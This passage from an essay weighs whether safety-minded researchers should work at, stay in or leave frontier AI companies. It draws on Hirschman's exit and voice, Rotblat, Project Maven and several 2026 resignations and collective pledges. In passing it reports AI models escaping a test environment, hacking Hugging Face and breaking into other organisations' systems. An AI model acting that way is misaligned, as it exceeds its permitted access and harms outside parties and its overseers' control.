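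OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses is a test of this. These losses measure how well the models predict text and show how quickly they are improving. Companies normally guard these numbers closely. They could serve as a shared measure for pacing. Zarkesh sees their publication as an olive branch, because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

But the letter also lists reasons to doubt this measure: OpenAI may prefer it because it suits OpenAI's competitive position, and the losses are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Anthropic might therefore reject the measure on its merits or to protect its lead, and might not know which was its real reason.

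Distrust can also be justified. A company that holds back because it trusts its rival too much gets a payoff of only 1 in the assurance game, and the less careful company wins. Zarkesh shows that Anthropic's staff have a motive to underestimate their rivals, which is a reason to check their estimates but does not prove that they are too low. The argument is a stronger objection to the race to the top. As summarised in EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), the point is that safety standards have limited reach among companies that do not trust or talk to one another.

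### Doing good inside a harmful company

Even if Anthropic's strategy fails, a safety researcher there may still do some good. Joe Rogero, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, disagrees. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), he writes that he always answers "No" when software engineers ask whether they should work at one.

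One of his reasons is that most safety work at these companies either helps them build more capable models or gives them an excuse to. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains it to give answers people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow human wishes, but it also turned them into chatbots that companies could sell.

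Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepts that safety research sometimes speeds up AI. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says the question is whether the benefit makes up for this. He finds it scary to imagine companies racing ahead with nobody doing safety research. He adds that a good idea from outside the companies does little until someone builds it into a product, which insiders are best placed to do.

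This is hard to settle by calculation. In the earlier worked example, one ordinary researcher brought advanced AI forward by about 1.4 hours in the first year, causing an expected 13,000 deaths. A safety researcher who speeds up the company half as much would cause an expected 6,500. Her work would make up for those deaths if it cut the chance of all 8 billion people dying by only 1 in 1.2 million. But nobody can measure so small a change, so she could spend ten years at the company without learning whether she had done more good than harm.

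Rogero is also sceptical that employees can steer a company. To do that, someone would have to gain influence, avoid adopting the company's outlook, push the whole organisation against its commercial incentives and survive the backlash. He has more sympathy for people who plan to stay and raise the alarm in an emergency, but he sees problems with this plan too. Companies are likely to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, since the company will keep her away from sensitive work afterwards. Because outsiders may not understand the evidence, she may keep waiting for something clearer until it is too late.

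The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, describes an opposing argument that if no treaty stops the race, a few safety-minded people inside a company could take important steps at critical moments. He thinks the argument came from the research group Redwood Research. Todd says this works because the first few safety researchers can take the easiest and most valuable opportunities.

That argument better supports joining a company with few safety researchers than joining Anthropic. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may already employ too many of them and that he is adding to the problem, which he accepts because the work he wants to do is there. But it is hard to be a safety researcher at a company that has few others. Todd says that people who disagree with their employer's mission tend to quit within a couple of years, and that most would do better to choose a company whose culture they share.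 The people who could do the most good as lone insiders are therefore rare, and many who think they are among them will be wrong.

### How a job changes judgement

When Carlsmith announced his move, the activist Holly Elmore summed it up as "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. She runs Pause AI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI. In *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, an interview with Shapira, she says no one can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic.

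Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, argues that one newcomer cannot influence a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and a race to win, and that the company will influence the newcomer instead. In 2016, however, she wanted safety-minded people to join OpenAI, which was still small enough for them to shape its culture. She believes that this chance was gone by the time ChatGPT made AI valuable.

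She considers silence the main harm. Some employees have signed agreements not to speak, and people outside the companies keep quiet because they hope to be hired or have friends who work there. When a reader asked what would happen if everyone who joined for safety reasons left, she answered that the companies would barely change but the safety movement would become clearer and more effective.

A reader of Elmore's post made the point about influence more precise. Most people probably believe they influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, but that cannot be true on average across a whole company.

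Her title is an overstatement, however. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Hubinger and Marks publicly backed Coxon's warning about extinction while working at Anthropic. Marks wrote that many people at AI companies desperately want to slow down, and that he does safety research there because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. Evidently working at Anthropic does not stop everyone from seeing the danger or talking about it. Another reader argued that people who want jobs in AI policy are under even more pressure to keep quiet, and that working at a company can give someone a better platform.

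Zarkesh's experience supports a milder version of Elmore's claim. Zarkesh had doubts about Anthropic while working there, but saw the full extent of the motivated reasoning behind staying only after leaving. It was hard to recognise because so many intelligent and well-meaning colleagues shared the same biases. An employee can still believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone while getting better at explaining why her employer has to keep building it.

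Carlsmith admits that shares in Anthropic could make him less willing to push for decisions that would hurt its business. He intends to live so that he could comfortably afford to quit or see the shares lose their value. A reader asked why he would take shares at all, arguing that someone who evaluates an AI model should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith answered that he would accept them for now, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and his family, but might give them up later.

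An Anthropic employee in the discussion said that his company shares hardly affected his decisions, and that his colleagues and his wish to keep a prestigious job affected him more. He may be right, but someone else pointed out that people do not notice everything that influences them. Promising to donate the shares only partly solves the problem, because the charity then loses money whenever the company does.

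Refusing shares can also harm safety research. Shares make up much of the pay at these companies, so if only safety researchers gave them up, their jobs would pay far less than capability jobs, and some good people would choose capability work. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the value of the shares in cash.

### Supporting a halt from inside

Critics also say that anyone who wants to restrain AI companies should do it from outside, because the companies have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith replies that a company is well placed to take some of the most useful steps towards restraint, such as showing the public credible evidence of danger. He also thinks it would be unwise to rely entirely on a halt that may never come.

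A reader who would have preferred Carlsmith to lobby for a treaty objected that he had ignored the option of working against the company. Carlsmith says his main doubt is whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that. His published case therefore lacks the most important comparison, between the job and the other work he could do. At best it shows that taking the job is better than doing nothing.

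His claim that employees can support a halt is true, since several people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. But when a reader asked why he had not signed it himself, he said that he supported the right kind of global prohibition, wanted to think more about the condition on public support, and might still sign.

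Insiders who say the race will go on anyway may be right that it would continue if one company stopped, but that doesn't mean nothing could stop it. TheWrap quotes Coxon asking researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. Someone who took the job because one company cannot end the race alone still has good reason to ask for rules that apply to every company.

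### The lesser evil

A researcher who joins a company she thinks is doing wrong, so that it will do less harm, is choosing what she sees as the lesser evil. Arendt discusses this reasoning in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*. In a passage quoted by the quotation collection WIST (2021), she says its weakness in politics is that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil. In another passage on WIST, she adds that totalitarian governments used the acceptance of lesser evils to condition officials and ordinary people to accept evil as such.

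An AI company is very different from a dictatorship. It doesn't terrorise its staff, and nobody has shown that its managers set out to corrupt them. It also makes some things that are plainly good, whereas the regime Arendt had in mind was committing mass murder. An employee who sincerely believes that Anthropic makes the world safer has not chosen an evil, though she may be mistaken. Arendt's warning applies to people who accept Carlsmith's third step, and think that the company may be doing harm but that their own job is an exception.

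The most important difference is that AI researchers can leave. Under the Nazis, a person who gave up public life usually had no effective way to oppose the regime. A researcher who quits can find another good job and criticise the company in the newspapers. Staying is therefore harder to excuse, because she can't say that leaving would have made her powerless.

But people can forget what they chose even when they don't live under a dictator. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic went from doubting whether to do capability research to wanting faster progress towards recursive self-improvement. An employee could have accepted each step because the alternative was to fall behind less careful rivals. Being free to leave may even make it easier to forget, since someone who chooses every day to stay has a strong motive to believe she is right.

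Carlsmith's essay gives him some protection against this. Before he started, he wrote that the company might help to destroy humanity and that its plan was not good enough. If he later finds himself playing down these dangers, he can reread the essay and ask what new evidence changed his mind.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

Since 2023, 80,000 Hours has summed up its advice on working at frontier AI companies as "it's complicated", but the advice itself has become more cautious.

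In its original guide, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, 80,000 Hours told people early in their careers that such a job would probably mainly affect their own skills, contacts and reputation. It thought speeding up AI was probably harmful overall, but that many jobs advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as reasonably inclined towards safety.

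80,000 Hours became more worried after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Altman in late 2023 and several senior safety researchers resigned in the spring of 2024. That August, it revised its guide to say that the vast majority of jobs at frontier AI companies mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI. It still recommended some jobs, such as alignment research and protecting models from theft, because they are aimed directly at the biggest risks. It had already limited the OpenAI listings on its job board to security and direct safety work.

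The revised guide also rejects the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better means doing more harm. High salaries also suggest that good candidates are scarce. The same reasoning works in favour of safety researchers, because a company that hires the best candidate for a safety job gets better safety work.

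By May 2026, Todd was emphasizing motives more. He observed that it is very convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. In his view, much of the disagreement about these jobs comes from different estimates of the risk. People who think alignment research is almost hopeless see an indefinite pause as the only option, and they consider a job at an AI company a distraction from it or worse. People who think humanity will probably get through want to improve its chances from inside the companies.

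### Conditions for staying

The arguments for working inside a dangerous company are strong enough to justify some people staying, but they are also convenient for someone who just wants to keep her job. An employee can guard against using them as an excuse by meeting four conditions, preferably before she starts.

She should be able to name the task that justifies her being there. "Making AI safer" is too vague, because it covers almost anything the company might ask her to do. Todd advises people to have a concrete strategy and to know why they need to carry it out at that company. Studying how the newest model deceives its users may require access to that model, but a researcher can learn a lot about how language models work in general from ones that anyone can download. Carlsmith's task passes this test, since only Anthropic decides what Claude's constitution contains. He admits, though,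 that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such documents, which better wording would not prevent. If the company moves her to other work, she needs a new justification for being there.

She also needs to be free to speak. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would get its approval only for writing about his own work there. He can publish anything else, including on AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He says he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing as much as he wants. Most junior employees couldn't negotiate such terms, but they can at least refuse to sign an agreement not to criticise the company after they leave. 80,000 Hours reports that, until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff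 to sign such agreements.

Financial independence depends on savings as well as salary. 80,000 Hours recommends that people in any career save at least six to twelve months' expenses. An employee who takes home $300,000 a year and spends $100,000 saves two years' expenses every year, while one who spends it all on a large mortgage may feel unable to quit even if she becomes convinced that her work is dangerous. Savings let an employee leave, but shares still give her a financial reason to stay and to agree with the company. If she has a say in whether a model is safe to release, she should refuse the shares or sell them as soon as she can. She will also find it easier to leave if she has good friends outside the company.

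Finally, she should write down what would make her leave. A reader of Elmore's post suggests that employees publicly commit to yellow lines, at which they would seriously consider leaving, and red lines, at which they would leave. A yellow line might be that managers have rejected her team's main recommendation twice in a year. A red line might be that the company has released a model that failed its own safety test. Todd recommends making such commitments to close friends who are willing to confront someone who breaks them. Carlsmith says he would leave if he concluded that working at Anthropic was a mistake, but he does not say what the company would have to do to convince him.

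Writing down in advance what would make one resign is most useful when a company changes gradually. Someone who joined Anthropic when it still planned not to accelerate frontier AI development could have written that she would leave if it gave up that plan. Without such a note, she would probably have compared each new policy with the one before it, and the difference might never have seemed large enough to resign over.

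## Leaving a company, silently or in public

An employee who resigns because her company has dropped a safety rule makes her objection clear, but she gives up her place in the meetings that might have restored the rule. The economist Albert Hirschman examined this trade-off in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it by speaking up, which he called voice.

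### When exit weakens voice

Hirschman began with a puzzle about Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though competition from lorries should have forced them to improve. He noticed that the customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, leaving few people to press for improvements. Managers could ignore the lost fares because the state covered the railways' losses.

The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Suppose 400 of an AI company's 2,000 researchers are seriously worried about catastrophe. If 200 of them resign and only one in ten of their replacements shares the worry, the company has 220 worried researchers instead of 400, and a manager who wants to skip a safety test meets about half as much resistance.

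The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. Hirschman thought loyalty helps, since people attached to an organisation try to change it before they give up on it. But a researcher loses this leverage once she leaves. Her resignation can still help her former colleagues if it makes their threats to leave more believable.

Managers can weaken voice without silencing anybody. Hirschman's example came from James Thomson, a historian who had worked in Lyndon Johnson's White House. Thomson later described how doubters there failed to stop the Vietnam War. Johnson continued to include them. When his aide Bill Moyers arrived at one meeting, the president greeted him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". George Ball, a senior diplomat, became the government's unofficial devil's advocate on the war. The doubters felt that they had done their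 duty, and everyone else felt that they had listened to both sides. But people could easily discount Ball's arguments because they knew in advance what he would say.

An AI company can treat its safety team in the same way. Even if the team recommends delaying every release, managers can thank it for its input and release each model on schedule. An employee should judge her influence by how often the company changed its plans because of her, not by how often it invited her to speak.

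### No exit from a public evil

Hirschman pointed out that nobody can escape a public evil by leaving the organisation that produces it, because the harm also reaches people outside. Someone who dislikes a brand of toothpaste can buy another and forget about it, but parents who move their child from a bad state school to a private one still live among people whom the bad school educated. Similarly, a researcher who quits OpenAI stops helping to build its models, but if one of those models causes a global catastrophe, she is in as much danger as her former colleagues.

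Hirschman thought this gives people a respectable reason to stay, since they would suffer too if the organisation got worse without them. He also thought it could trap them, because the worse the organisation becomes, the more harm there is to prevent. A person's reason for staying can therefore grow stronger at the same time as the case for leaving. A safety researcher who stayed to restrain a fairly careful company may find it even harder to leave if the company becomes reckless.

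In Hirschman's view, leaving an organisation that produces a public evil means resigning in protest and fighting it from outside. A researcher who leaves quietly gives up the influence she had inside the company and gains none outside it.

### Two scientists who refused

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of the year, he had learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one, so he resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

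Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project without telling his colleagues why. Security officers had accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and although he could show that this was false, he agreed to keep his reasons for leaving from his colleagues. They heard that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. The project continued without him and tested a bomb in July 1945. The United States dropped two on Japan in August.

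In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled why colleagues who shared his doubts had stayed. Some wanted to find out whether the bomb would work before they joined any debate about its use. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to campaign for controls afterwards. Others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

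Rotblat had far more influence once he spoke publicly. In 1955 he signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein that warned that nuclear war could cause human extinction. Two years later he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately to discuss arms control. These contacts contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, although the governments also had their own reasons to sign it.

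People who had stayed on the Manhattan Project could do this work too. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on it in Chicago, also attended the first Pugwash meeting. In July 1945, he and 69 colleagues had signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. The petition never reached President Truman, and neither it nor Rotblat's silent exit affected the bombing.

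The American mathematician Norbert Wiener made his refusal public. During the Second World War he had studied how to predict the path of an aircraft so that guns could hit it. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company developing missiles asked him for a report on this work. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, scientists could no longer assume that sharing information was innocent. He said he would publish nothing more that irresponsible militarists might use to do damage.

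Wiener knew that the company could get the report elsewhere with some effort. He admitted that his refusal was largely a formality, but he was glad of the chance to raise the issue. There is no sign that he slowed the development of American missiles. He kept his professorship at MIT, a position from which people would listen to him. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, to warn him that automatic factories could put union members out of work and to offer his help.

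### Why most people leave quietly

Officials who leave a government rarely protest in public. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied 389 resignations by senior American officials between 1900 and 1970. Only 34, just under 9%, protested publicly when they left. Some of the others left for reasons such as money or health, not disagreement, so the share of dissenters who spoke out must have been higher. But silent dissent was common. Robert McNamara came to doubt the Vietnam War while running it as defence secretary. He left in 1968 and did not publicly call the war a mistake until 1995.

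Weisband and Franck blamed a political culture that prizes loyalty to the team. An American official who attacked the president when resigning could expect to lose friends and had little hope of another senior post. British ministers protested much more often. A minister who resigns usually keeps a seat in Parliament, and so has a place to speak and a way back into government.

AI researchers are in some ways freer than the American officials, because many other employers want their skills. But they have no equivalent of a seat in Parliament. A researcher who resigns from a company immediately loses access to its models and data, and a year later she may know little about what it is doing. If she wants to keep her influence, she needs to decide before she resigns where she will speak from.

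### Project Maven

Google's employees won the best-known victory for refusal in the technology industry. In 2017, the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage, and Google took a contract to help. Many employees learned of the contract only in early 2018. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 3,000 employees signed a petition against it. In the petition, they told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company should stay out of the business of war. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees resigned.

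In June 2018, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles, promising not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

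The employees had used exit and voice together. A dozen resignations could hardly have hurt a company with more than 80,000 staff, but they showed that some of the people who had signed the petition meant it. Giving in also cost Google little, because the contract was tiny compared with its revenue. A frontier AI company that stopped training new models would be giving up its main business, so its staff would need to apply far more pressure.

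Project Maven continued without Google. The data analysis company Palantir took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft also won related contracts. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for a system that grew out of the project. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the system let about 20 people do targeting work that had once taken about 2,000. Google's refusal may have delayed the Pentagon, since the company was unusually good at image recognition, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of any delay.

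Google's restraint lasted less than seven years. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, a much harsher response than in 2018. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. In 2026 it made the deal with the Pentagon that led Alex Turner to leave Google DeepMind.

Eight years after the petition, Anthropic faced a similar choice as a company. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reports that Project Maven was by then using Anthropic's model, and that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use the model in autonomous kill chains, in which software finds a target and attacks it without a human decision. Anthropic thought its AI was not yet reliable enough to avoid harming Americans. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and eventually signed one with OpenAI that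 allows such use, so the company was replaced much as a single engineer can be.

Employees elsewhere had tried to prevent this. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that in February two coalitions, which included workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked their own companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms as well. If they had succeeded, the Pentagon would have had few comparable American suppliers left. The 2018 Google petition could not have achieved this because it addressed only one company.

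### What researchers say they would do

Between the two disputes, in September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked what the researchers would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Of the respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online.

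If 31% of the 3,000 people who signed the Maven petition had resigned, Google would have lost more than 900 employees. It lost about a dozen, or 0.4% of the signatories. The comparison is partly unfair to the employees. The survey counted threats to resign together with resignations, and people who only threaten to leave can stay if the company gives in, as Google did. Project Maven also analysed video and did not fire weapons.

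The military deals of 2026 are a better test, because OpenAI's contract allows autonomous kill chains and Google's reportedly permits killer drones. Some employees wrote letters, Turner left, and Google DeepMind staff in London began a union drive and discussed a research strike. Far fewer than a third of the researchers at either company resigned.

Even in 2019, the survey probably overstated researchers' willingness to resign. Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 people, but only 524 answered any of the questions, and those who cared about ethics may have been more likely to reply. Respondents could also say they would resign without having to do it. Many had no large shareholding to lose at the time, and most of their employers were unlikely to work on autonomous weapons soon. An AI company that wants to know how its staff will react to a controversial decision would learn more from finding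 out how many have savings and other job offers than from a survey like this one.

### Three departures in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton left Anthropic in 2026 because they feared for the world, but did very different things afterwards.

Sharma, who led safeguards research, resigned in February. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) quotes his complaint that the team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". His letter mentioned AI and bioweapons among several connected crises. He said he hoped to write and study poetry, and planned to move back to Britain and become invisible for a while. He warned the public but did not ask companies or legislators for anything specific, so even readers who agreed with him would not have known what to support.

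Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a language model acquires most of its basic abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he had switched to safety research only a week before he resigned on 8 September. A week was too short to test whether he could do good from inside the company. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post in full. He wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. He was optimistic that companies and countries could coordinate.

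He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he risked his own money by criticising it just as harshly. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about where the race would lead, and his post exposed no hidden misconduct.

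Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon, to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that the tools for limiting the speed of AI progress can be built, but that the political will to use them is missing. He doubts that will can appear while only the companies can see what their newest models can do. A company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He hopes to show at METR that independent checks are possible, and he calls on the public to demand reports of accidents and near misses.

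Former insiders soon know less and less about the company they left. Benton's move addresses this problem, because an evaluator with access to a company's models can keep learning about them. An evaluator also does not need the company to do well. But the company can limit what an evaluator sees or publishes, so Benton is still dependent, in a different way.

### What Coxon's resignation changed

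Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Fewer people than that probably saw it, since one person can view a post several times, but earlier resignations still drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter drew about a million in its first two days.

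Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon simply had a better argument. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon had an audience that already distrusted the industry. Sharma resigned just as that change began. Lichtenberg also mentions availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right.

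Hubinger and Marks, who had not resigned, also supported Coxon publicly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A company can dismiss a former employee as bitter or ill-informed more easily than it can dismiss the head of its own alignment team. According to The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said what they had all been saying. In this case, exit strengthened voice, but Hirschman's warning still applies if many of the people who spoke up now follow Coxon out of the company.

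It is hard to measure how much the post changed the public's beliefs. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of American adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely in a survey that ended in early June 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk in a Politico poll held a week after Coxon's post. The first two results differ by 26 percentage points even though both predate the post, so differences in wording and sampling could easily explain the later rise.

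Coxon may have had more effect on how important people think the issue is. In Jain's survey, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought it likely that AI would wipe out humanity but did not put AI in their top two. Politicians paid more attention after the post. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

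Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by late September, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. These views do not amount to support for Coxon's possible ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and in the Politico poll 48% favoured a pause while 31% wanted development to continue unabated.

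Executives also changed what they said. Within days, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to a joint slowdown, and Amodei published his essay on pacing. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea of pacing. But the companies had other reasons to worry, so Coxon probably sped up a change that had already begun. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and many employees had signed the letter on pacing.

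There is much less evidence that he slowed the development of AI. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training to investigate incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Anthropic later delayed its next big training run, as Shaya Zarkesh's letter acknowledges, but METR found in October that the company was still improving its models about twice as fast as before.

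OpenAI also put off selling its shares to the public. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Altman gave growing concern about safety as the main reason. The article leaves open whether OpenAI had planned the delay anyway. Nolan reported on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, that the company's timetable had already slipped towards 2027, which suggests the delay was already planned. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale.

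Even a small effect on the companies' plans would matter more than the loss of Coxon's labour. In the earlier worked example, one ordinary resignation delayed a company by 1.4 hours in the first year. If public pressure after a resignation delays a training run by a single day, and nothing else makes up the time, the delay is about 17 times as long. The same pressure could lead to a law, although in this case the early results were modest. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, that President Trump rejected it, and that the companies signed a non-binding code of conduct at the White House in September.

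### Bengio's appeal

In October 2026, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked other researchers to follow Coxon. Bengio helped develop deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and trained some of the people who now work at the companies. In his open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admits that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He thinks safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their aim of making the next model easier to ship.

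Bengio does not condemn everyone who stays. He admits that "there are real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink. He repeated the request in November in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, saying that researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing.

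Marks stays at Anthropic because he hopes his own research will make extinction less likely. Bengio doubts company safety work in general, but to persuade Marks, he would have to show that Marks's own research mainly helps Anthropic sell models, or that Marks could do better work elsewhere.

Bengio offers an alternative. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that it needs time and people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in recruiting the researchers he addresses, though recruiting them to a nonprofit would not make him rich. LawZero also builds AI, so a researcher who thinks nobody should build advanced AI yet would need to ask how its systems differ from the ones she has refused to work on.

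The appeal's effect would depend on how many researchers answered it. If all 400 worried researchers in the earlier example left, the company would lose a fifth of its research staff at once and could not easily hide the reason. It would also lose nearly everyone who might object to its next decision. If only ten left, the work would hardly slow down, but most of the internal opposition would remain. Bengio asks each reader to search her own conscience, which makes it hard for her to know how many others will leave.

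He also says little about political work. He doubts that governments will regulate AI in time, although he had briefed the United Nations Security Council on the danger the week before. A researcher who moves to LawZero no longer adds to the frontier companies' work, but she changes the conditions they compete under only if governments or rival companies adopt what she builds.

### Leaving together

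Researchers can avoid some of the weaknesses of individual exit by coordinating. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal from 2026, suggests a conditional pledge. Each signatory would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for a fixed number of months once a set number of employees at each frontier AI company had made the same promise. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

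A website would check where people worked and publish how many at each company had signed the pledge, without naming the companies. It would reveal the signatories' names only if the pledge took effect. A worried researcher could then see how many others were ready to act without risking her job. The proposal was inspired by biologists who agreed to stop trying to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

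The requirement that every company take part protects signatories from handing the lead to a rival, but it also lets the least worried workforce block everyone else. Suppose the threshold is 100 signatories at each of seven companies, and the totals are 400, 350, 300, 120, 90, 5 and 5. Although 1,270 people have signed, nobody has to stop, because two companies are below the threshold. The proposal's list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose employees might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. It raises the question of whether a version without Chinese researchers would be worthwhile. One reader warned that the less safety-minded companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a long stoppage would have to include at least some of those companies.

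If a quarter of the researchers at every company stopped work for three months, and progress is proportional to labour, AI would fall about three weeks behind schedule. The stoppage is mainly meant to persuade governments to act by showing them so many experts refusing to work. According to the proposal, if almost nobody signed, that would show that the industry cannot regulate itself. But companies could just as easily present the low number as evidence that their staff are not very worried.

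Foreign researchers would risk the most. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled employees, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing her job. A nonprofit could offer to hire these researchers, since many research nonprofits are exempt from the annual limit on new H-1B visas, but it would need real work for dozens of them at short notice.

A union could protect some of these people without asking anyone to resign. It could negotiate a contract that lets the company dismiss staff only for a good reason, gives foreign employees longer notice and protects anyone who reports a safety failure. It would have less influence over the race itself. American law makes employers bargain about pay, hours and working conditions but generally leaves business strategy to managers, so a company could probably refuse to bargain about whether to train its next model. The law also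 doesn't protect supervisors, who may include many heads of research teams, and it often allows companies to replace strikers permanently.

Employees have one legal advantage over their employers. Benton points out that rival companies may break antitrust law if they agree to slow down. American law largely exempts workers who act together over their own labour, so staff at several companies might be able to jointly refuse to build advanced AI sooner than their chief executives could reach an agreement. The organisers would still need legal advice on how far the exemption extends.

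The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is trying to organise people across companies. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. According to The Irish Times, it wants stronger safeguards and a way for workers to collectively hold a company to its safety commitments. Mishkin acknowledged that many employees were wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. The coalition could, for example, ask members at every company to refuse work on any model that had failed its developer's own safety test. A company could easily replace or ignore one employee who refused, but several hundred would be much harder to replace, at least while companies still need people to do the research.

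## Working for rules that bind every competitor

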